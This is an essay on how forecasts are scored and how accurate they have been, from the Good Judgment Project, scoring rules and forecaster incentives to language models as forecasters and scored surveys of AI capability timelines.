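Predictions can be scored as imaginary tickets that each pay 100 dollars if the prediction comes true and are priced by how likely informed people think it is. Tickets on all the cautious predictions cost 800 dollars and pay 800, so a buyer gains nothing from that forecaster's advice. Tickets on all the bold predictions cost 100 dollars and pay 400, and four or more of those long shots would come true by luck about once in 80 tries. The forecaster with the 40 percent hit rate is therefore far more informative than the one with 80 percent.

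A forecaster who was right 40 percent of the time may have made bold predictions or just poor ones, so an auditor needs to know what informed people expected when the forecasts were made. Muehlhauser suggests polling educated people about the same statements at the time, or extending the existing trend as a baseline. Hardly anyone did either for these old collections, and an auditor can't run the poll now because people know the outcomes.

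The bold forecaster may also be badly calibrated. His hit rate is the same whether he gave each prediction a 40 percent chance or a 90 percent chance, so it can't measure calibration unless he stated how sure he was. Muehlhauser found that most long-range forecasters gave little or no indication of their confidence, or used words such as "likely" that mean different things to different readers. Kahn and Wiener, a partial exception, were informative about computers but badly overconfident overall.

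### Numbers, dates and expertise

The strongest agreement among the studies is that forecasts built on numerical data beat expert opinion. Both Fye's and Mullins's teams found this, and cost models similarly beat expert surveys on energy technologies. Albright and the Army scientists found information technologies easier to predict, and Fye's team found the same for computers and robots but could not explain it. Albright's explanation is that computing has followed a long, steady trend. If so, the two findings partly overlap, because a field with good trend data suits forecasters who use numerical data.

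The evidence conflicts on whether forecasts become less accurate at longer horizons. Fye's team found that accuracy fell steeply beyond ten years, and Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse than his predictions for 2009. Mullins found no such decline, with hit rates of 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 and 36 percent beyond that. Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so the study couldn't detect an earlier drop. The 30 percent rule also allows distant forecasts a larger error, 7.5 years either way at 25 years but only 1.5 at five. Neither point explains why forecasts for 11 to 20 years ahead did more than twice as well in Mullins's data as long-range forecasts did in Fye's. Shorter horizons are probably easier to forecast, but these studies are weak evidence of how much easier.

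Forecasters often get the technology right and the date wrong, though Mullins's data suggest that this is not the usual kind of failure. At least six of the 15 military statements that the Army scientists marked below half were still promising lines of research. Of the 271 failed forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, about 84 described events that happened outside the allowed window. The other 187 or so described events that had not happened, or conditions that didn't hold in the stated year.

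Mullins and Fye's team both concluded that forecasters set dates too early about as often as too late. This understates how often they were too early, because a timing error can't be measured until the event happens. Only about a third of the RAND experts' forecasts had come true at all. Those events arrived about six years sooner than predicted on average, so counting only them makes the experts look too cautious.

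The most disputed question is whether knowing a field makes predictions about it more accurate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with the outcomes and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. But some trend forecasts have failed in ways that knowledge of the field should have prevented. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and expected homes to have a great many by 2005. In 2001, when life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide, Kurzweil expected it to be rising by more than a year every year within a decade.

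These findings are compatible if expertise helps people who study the data and the mechanism behind a trend but does little for specialists who are asked to guess. Wise also found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Buyers who read maturity charts usually care about those effects.

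## Experiments on forecasting formats and incentives

Old predictions rarely show why some forecasters were more accurate than others. The RAND experts may have done worse than forecasters who extended trends because asking experts is a poor method, or because they had harder questions. An experiment can separate these explanations by assigning people to methods at random and scoring them on the same events. The largest experiments of this kind were part of a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers and gave different groups different training and working conditions.

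### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30 percent chance. If she says 30 percent, she scores 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't, so she expects 0.21 on average. If she says 50 percent, she scores 0.25 either way. If she says 0 percent, she scores 1 three times in ten, for an average of 0.30. Her expected score for any answer is

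0.21 + (stated probability − 0.30)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because a forecaster's expected score gets worse if she reports a probability higher or lower than the one she believes.

Rules that look just as reasonable can fail this test. If we score her on the distance between her probability and the outcome, without squaring it, her expected penalty is 0.42 if she honestly reports 30 percent and only 0.30 if she reports 0. She would do best by rounding every belief to 0 or 100 percent, whichever is closer.

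The Brier score gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be careful. A forecaster who reports 25 percent when she believes 30 percent worsens her score by 0.0025 on average, which is hardly enough to justify an afternoon of research.

### Training, teams and the best forecasters

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the first two years of the tournament. In the first year, they randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25. The training took about 45 minutes. The probability version taught people to look for base rates, average several estimates, extend trends and beware of overconfidence. A typical question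 was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers until a question closed.

The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, when teams had at most 15 members. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so these figures are half of theirs.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
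|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained in probability | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training took 45 minutes and cut the error of people working alone by about 8 percent for most of a year, which is a very good result for so little time. Teamwork cut error by 17 percent in the first week and 38 percent in the last. The two gains don't simply add up, since trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week. The comparison probably understates the effect of training, because some of the "untrained" volunteers had taken the scenario course the year before.

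The superforecasters were the top 2 percent of the first year, 60 people whom Mellers and colleagues placed in five elite teams. They made about half as many errors, by this measure, as ordinary trained forecasters working alone. This part of the study was not randomised, and no equally good group worked alone for comparison, so the effects of skill, teamwork and effort are hard to separate. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, while other forecasters made about 1.5. But their results did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year success had been luck.

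Most volunteers were fairly well calibrated except when they were certain. Forecasts of 100 percent made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70 percent of the time. Training reduced this overconfidence. The superforecasters were better calibrated than everyone else, but much of their advantage came from distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

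Better methods can still do worse on a single question. In 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the base rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 (lower is better), as if they had said 15 percent throughout, and untrained individuals scored 0.66.

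### What rounding to words costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs privately agreed that the plan had about a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) starts from this story and measures how much information such phrases lose.

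Researchers took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, rounded each to the midpoint of its category and scored it again. With three categories, which is roughly what "low", "moderate" and "high confidence" provide, every forecast above 67 percent became 83 percent. The table shows the median increase in the Brier score.

| Number of equal categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
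|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Three | 7.3% | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| Two | 22.1% | 9.9% | 141.7% |

The percentages for superforecasters make the loss of accuracy look larger than it is. If a forecaster says 97 percent and the event happens, rounding to 83 percent raises the error score from 0.0009 to 0.028. That is a 31-fold increase, but both are good forecasts. Still, coarse categories clearly reduce accuracy most for the best forecasters, while using seven categories barely affects the accuracy of untrained volunteers.

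After allowing for overall accuracy, Friedman and colleagues found that practice, probability training and working in a team predicted who benefited from precision, but education and numeracy did not. A publisher could therefore train its staff to use finer probabilities.

All the volunteers answered in numbers and the researchers did the rounding, so the experiment measures the information lost by using categories but not the misunderstanding that happens when a reader turns words back into odds. Kennedy's mistake was a misunderstanding of this kind, so verbal labels probably do more harm than these figures show.

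This is the nearest test of a label such as "2 to 5 years", which also puts different forecasts into one category. Suppose three entries have chances of 20, 50 and 80 percent of maturing within five years, and all carry the same label. A reader who takes the label to mean 50 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.25, even though that reader is perfectly calibrated. A reader who knows the three separate chances has an expected score of 0.19. The label therefore makes the expected score almost a third worse.

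### Markets, polls and better averages

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested markets against polls, in which people state probabilities directly. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 forecasters to a market or a poll and compared the results on 261 events.

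Market prices beat the simple average of the poll answers. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the calibration of the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions, the part of the test most like a technology forecast. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that the analysis left out the superforecasters, so the result is about ordinary volunteers.

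A buyer of forecasts can use markets and polls together. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls* that combining market prices with people's own stated probabilities gave better forecasts than the prices alone. The traders evidently knew things that their trades didn't fully convey.

The best algorithm in the tournament also pushed the average away from 50 percent. To see why this can help, suppose events of a certain kind happen 10 percent of the time, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 30 percent. The average is 30 percent, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should estimate about 62 percent. If the two forecasters had read the same article, 30 percent would be right. The correct adjustment therefore depends on how much of their information the forecasters share, and a published consensus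 doesn't normally include that.

### Prizes for coming first

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts when forecasters care about the score itself. Most contests reward the best score, which can encourage exaggeration. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one forecaster who thinks an event has an 80 percent chance and another who thinks it has a 90 percent chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she says 95 percent instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80 percent chance.

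Forecasters do exploit this. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then chose the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a deterministic rule can always make honesty the strictly best policy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is (1 + her score − her rival's score) / 2, where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example, the first forecaster's chance of winning, by her own estimate, is 50.5 percent if she reports honestly and 49.4 percent if she says 95 percent. Honesty is now the better policy, but only slightly, and the winner on a single question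 is chosen almost at random. With many independent questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches certainty.

The damage from ordinary contests may be limited. The Good Judgment Project paid volunteers the same whatever their accuracy, but it published leader boards and gave the superforecaster title by rank. Its volunteers were still generally well calibrated. Exaggeration can even help a reader who averages many forecasts, though not a company that buys only one. When forecasters exaggerate what they alone know, a simple average of their forecasts gives less weight to what they all know. In one theoretical model, this makes it more accurate than an average of honest forecasts.

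### Reputation

Most professional forecasters never enter a formal contest, but they want clients to think well of them. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models how this affects their forecasts. Suppose the common view is that a technology will take 10 years to become mainstream, and an analyst's own research points to 4. If she trusts both equally, her honest forecast is 7.

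Her clients will later judge her research by how close it came to the truth. If they assume she is honest, they will infer from a forecast of 7 that her research pointed to 4. But she expects the true figure to be about 7, so she would rather they believed her research pointed to 7. She can give that impression by forecasting 8.5, which is closer to the common view.

Clients who understand that a forecaster leans towards the common view will stop taking her forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that her forecasts then no longer lean that way on average, but become less precise. A label of "5 to 10 years" is a reasonable example of such a forecast, since it fits estimates of 7 and 8.5 years equally well.

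A winner-take-all contest pushes her the other way. If the true figure is close to 4, few rivals will have forecast it, so she will share the prize with hardly anyone. She therefore forecasts below 7, giving her own research more weight than it deserves. Data on professional forecasters fit the contest model better than the idea that they lean towards the consensus, because people who forecast unusually high figures tend to overshoot. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later combined both motives in one model with a third, plain bias. The carmakers' promises of 2017 probably owed more to bias than to either of the other motives.

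These theories are about forecasters whose clients soon see what happened, as they do with a forecast of annual growth. Clients can judge little of a ten-year technology forecast until most of them have forgotten it, so the analyst is likely to care more about how it sounds today. We should therefore expect incentives to harm technology forecasts more than forecasts of next year's economy.

### Paying for forecasts that resolve late

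Prediction markets give traders only a weak incentive to correct forecasts about distant dates, because their money is tied up until the answer is known. Suppose a contract pays one dollar in ten years if an event happens, and traders could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is then worth about 68 cents today. If everyone believes the event has a 5 percent chance, a contract that pays if it happens is worth about 3 cents, and one that pays if it doesn't is worth about 64 cents. Betting against the event is therefore profitable only when its price is above about 36 cents. The market could show 30 percent for an event that every trader thinks is 5 percent likely, and no one would have a reason to correct it. For a question that closes in one year, the threshold is only about 9 cents.

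An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money it holds. Without interest, prices on distant questions are poor estimates of what traders believe, especially for unlikely events.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The organiser can pay them as soon as everyone has answered, without waiting for the outcome. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to try to do the same.

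In a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive to be accurate. Karger and colleagues then asked superforecasters to predict one another's estimates of how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. No one can observe the true effects, because each policy was either adopted or not.

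The method's weakness is that it pays forecasters for agreeing with each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who departs from the others loses the prize. If the others know that one person will always do the work, only the 500 million forecast is stable. The organiser therefore needs forecasters who have a reputation for diligence and who know that the others do too.

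Private knowledge is a harder problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure report should ignore it if she thinks nobody in the other group has seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large groups make this unlikely. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is about half a percent. But if each has a 1 percent chance, it is about 60 percent. Much of what specialists know about an immature technology is about as hard to find as the second report, and reciprocal scoring would reward them for leaving it out.

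Reciprocal scoring would not have improved the 2017 forecasts about self-driving cars, because the executives making them could have predicted one another's forecasts very well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary scoring on questions that do resolve. They would also use it to judge which questions are worth asking, and they acknowledge that the gains may not extend beyond a planning horizon of one to five years.

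### Forecasts over 25 years

Some long-range forecasts have known outcomes. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists to estimate the chance that particular countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

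Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. At 25 years the specialists scored about 0.05. Giving every listed country a 12 percent chance, the share that actually acquired nuclear weapons, would have scored about 0.10. Specialists had no advantage on borders, where both groups scored between 0.09 and 0.10. Errors on borders also grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast as errors on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb follows better-understood principles than breaking up a country.

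Specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, compared with 13 percent for generalists. If a war had started before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse on that question, at 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for disasters like this because it penalizes forecasters far more heavily for giving almost no chance to something that then happens.

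Many forecasters also failed to raise their estimates enough for longer periods. If the risk is constant, a 20 percent chance in five years becomes 36 percent in ten and 67 percent in 25. People who gave at least 10 percent for the first five years mostly gave lower estimates for longer periods than a constant risk implies. A publisher could catch such mistakes by asking its analysts for the chance that a technology will mature by each of several dates.

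The evidence is encouraging but thin. Only 47 people took part (13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997), they spent about a minute on each country, and researchers cannot assign expertise at random. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose events that change slowly. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later paper on the same data, says that most of the questions were probably easy compared with those in other tournaments. It also finds that the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons grew as the forecasts extended further into the future. Technologies appear on a maturity chart because somebody expects them to change quickly, so they are harder to forecast.

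### What carries over to technology

Friedman and colleagues analysed forecasts made an average of 76 days before the question closed. A ten-year forecast covers a period about 48 times as long. Some of the methods that worked in the tournament should lose less of their effectiveness than others over that longer period.

Training in base rates and trends is the most likely to carry over to long-range forecasting, because extending trends also worked well in the old long-range forecasts and for energy costs. Stating a number instead of a word takes almost no extra effort at any horizon.

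Teamwork and frequent updating probably carry over less well to ten-year forecasts. Volunteers' scores improved greatly as a question neared its end, and teams gained most in the last week, when there was news to share. In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than someone answering 50 percent to a yes-or-no question. People making ten-year forecasts spend most of the decade in conditions like that first week. Tournament forecasters also saw their scores on dozens of questions a year, while someone who makes only ten-year forecasts will see three or four rounds of results in a career. Intermediate questions, such as adoption after two years, would give them some feedback.

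### AI systems as forecasters

Language models could supply far more forecasts than any panel of volunteers. In a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus from July to October 2023, which attracted 843 participants, OpenAI's GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median human forecast. Its forecasts were not statistically better than answering 50 percent to every question.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and developers have since trained models specifically to forecast. Researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a small model with 8 billion parameters on open-ended questions about future events. On questions from May to August 2025, it was competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. Its calibration also improved on other kinds of tests, and its long-term predictions became more consistent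 with each other.

Machines can also help write the questions, which is tedious work for people. One automated system started from 2,500 texts, links and topics and produced 14,073 questions with full resolution criteria. Checks for quality, ambiguity, difficulty and whether anyone could establish the answer left 1,793, and removing duplicates left 1,499. Almost nine in ten questions failed the checks, which suggests that clear criteria are hard for machines to write too. But a machine can produce enough drafts to make discarding most of them practical.

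A proper scoring rule can work much as it does in theory only when it is used to train a model. A developer can apply the rule to thousands of questions, and the model has no clients or career to protect. The incentive problem returns when developers compete for first place on a public ranking, because they may improve their chances by submitting forecasts more extreme than the model's best estimates.

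None of this shortens the wait to score a ten-year forecast, but language models allow a back-test that people can't do, because people can't forget the last decade. A model trained only on text written before 2016 could forecast the technology of 2026, and researchers could score it the same day. They would have to be sure that the training data contained no later text, because a model that had already read about ChatGPT would seem to predict generative AI when it was only recalling it.

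## Surveys and tournaments on AI capability, scored

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting when AI will reach human level. Researchers have also collected forecasts since 2016 of when AI will do narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

### Old dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for machines that could match human thinking. They counted 62 of the 95 as expert predictions. About a third of the expert predictions (21) and 13 of the other 33 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

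This clustering around 20 years is a bad sign. If one person says "in 20 years" in 1970 and another says it in 2000, they are predicting 1990 and 2020, so the 20 years probably reflects habit more than evidence about AI. Twenty years is also convenient for predictors, because it is soon enough to make their work seem relevant and too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass them. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

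Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but a spreadsheet error had produced that result. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the column they had read as "expert" actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil had each been counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 percent for people working specifically on human-level AI, 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The groups are small, but the clustering seems real, and the other AI researchers were less prone to it than futurists.

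### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who found the error, has since led the main surveys of AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 and asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers with those from 2022 and 2023.

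| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could do every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50 percent date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two answered much like the rest, so the shift is probably real. Industry researchers were about 60 percent as likely as average to respond, so the survey may have missed some of the people who knew most about unreleased systems.

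Dates for individual tasks moved much less. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. The 2025 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 gave earlier dates for many milestones than the 2016 group. Because dates have moved in both directions, a change of a few years in one survey is weak evidence that researchers have learned anything.

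The answers also depended on the form of the question. In 2023, half of the researchers named a year for each of three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent), and their combined 50 percent date was 17 years away. The other half gave a probability for each of several fixed periods, and their 50 percent date was 34 years away. The two questions are logically equivalent. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

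The gap also appears for small tasks. In 2016, researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a Top 40 song gave a median answer of 10 years. Those asked for the probability that AI would do this within 10 years gave a median of 27.5 percent. Someone citing expert expectations could therefore choose either forecast.

The gap between the dates for tasks and jobs is even larger. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the 2023 survey's date for jobs is 69 years later. Some researchers may have been thinking of adoption, although the question was only about feasibility. At least one of the two dates is badly wrong, and possibly both are.

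### The 2016 milestones ten years later

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, scored the 32 smaller milestones from the first survey. He judged that AI had reached 10 of them by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' forecasts. He calculated a Brier score of 0.19, then raised it to 0.21 after changing his mind about two milestones. The researchers had got the average pace about right. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had divided every wait by 1.5.

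By December 2026 the overall pace still looks reasonable, but the errors on particular tasks are much larger. Suppose we call a milestone early if AI reached it more than two years before the researchers' 50 percent date, on time if it came within two years of that date, and late if two years went by without a public demonstration. The results are then roughly these:

| Result | Number | Milestones |
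|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 | History essays, simple Python code, open-ended factual questions, questions without a settled answer, explaining game moves, video of a scene from a new angle, the Putnam mathematics competition, publishable mathematics |
| On time | 8 | Poker, sorting long lists, simple factual questions, transcription, translation, reading aloud, grouping unfamiliar objects, recognizing an object seen once |
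| Late | 4 | Angry Birds, StarCraft II played from the screen, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry |
| No clear verdict | 12 | Among them pop songs, bestselling novels, LEGO assembly, telephone banking and a robot running race |

The 50 percent dates have passed for 21 of the milestones, and AI has clearly reached 16, including three whose dates are still ahead. The total is fairly close to the forecast, partly because faster progress than expected in language and mathematics offset slower progress in games and physical work.

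The mathematics forecasts were the least accurate. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students, around 2050, and to prove publishable theorems routinely around 2060. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam. In 2023, researchers still expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove publishable theorems routinely and 27 years for it to solve a famous open problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in his blog post "The Mathocalypse". The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November. Armstrong and Sotala had used it as an example of a result whose date nobody can predict, because it depends on a new insight.

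The late milestones are not certain failures. The researchers were asked when one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to, but a scorer can see only what labs have done. In 2019 Google DeepMind's StarCraft system outranked 99.8 percent of active players but did not beat the very best, and the lab then turned to other problems. A serious effort might master Angry Birds in a few weeks. Laundry is a better example of slow progress, because robotics companies have tried hard to automate it.

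### Superforecasters and specialists in 2022

The AI researchers had no special training in forecasting, so skilled forecasters might have done better. In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants forecast threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

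By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
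|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. We can't score the benchmark figures this way, because nobody could have set the exact results as thresholds in advance.

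The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

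The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

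### One-year forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, runs a yearly survey that anyone can take. The 421 people who forecast 2025 were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
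|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
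| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's. Two were nearly exact, one was too high and two were too low. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent and the best SWE-bench score from 55 to 72 percent. Anyone who answered after that had much less improvement left to predict on those two benchmarks.

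Forecasters' written reasons help explain the misses. On Cybench, some thought the test was hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend, and many expected labs to keep quiet about good hacking scores. On SWE-bench, they expected labs to tune their models for a popular test and scores to climb quickly towards the maximum. This reasoning was sensible, but scores ended up about seven points below the median forecast.

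The revenue forecast was the largest miss. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure for OpenAI, and the true combined revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains about two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

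Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. These errors run in opposite directions, so general optimism or pessimism about AI is unlikely to explain both.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up, for an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50 percent on every question. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy, and OpenAI itself decided the outcomes. It removed a fourth category, persuasion, in April 2025, so that question could not be scored.

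Public concern about AI rose less than forecast, but the forecast may have been early, because the Center for AI Safety reported a surge of attention to AI risk in September 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new round of questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, with answers due at the end of this month.

### Panels and open questions

An open online survey attracts people who already follow AI closely, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), recruits a broader group and questions it repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update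 Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the panel again answered a question from its first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeating a question can show whether people revise their forecasts steadily or only after a shock, years before the outcome is known.

LEAP asked panelists for the probability that AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, so the November 2026 proof settles that question. The same proof might not count under the wording used by Grace and colleagues, who had asked about AI solving such a problem "without more input from humans".

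The LEAP panel also predicted what share of its members would judge each of several scenarios the best match for AI progress. The first report presented these shares as probabilities, which made the result hard to interpret. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected, because a vote share is not the probability of an outcome. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute corrected the wording.

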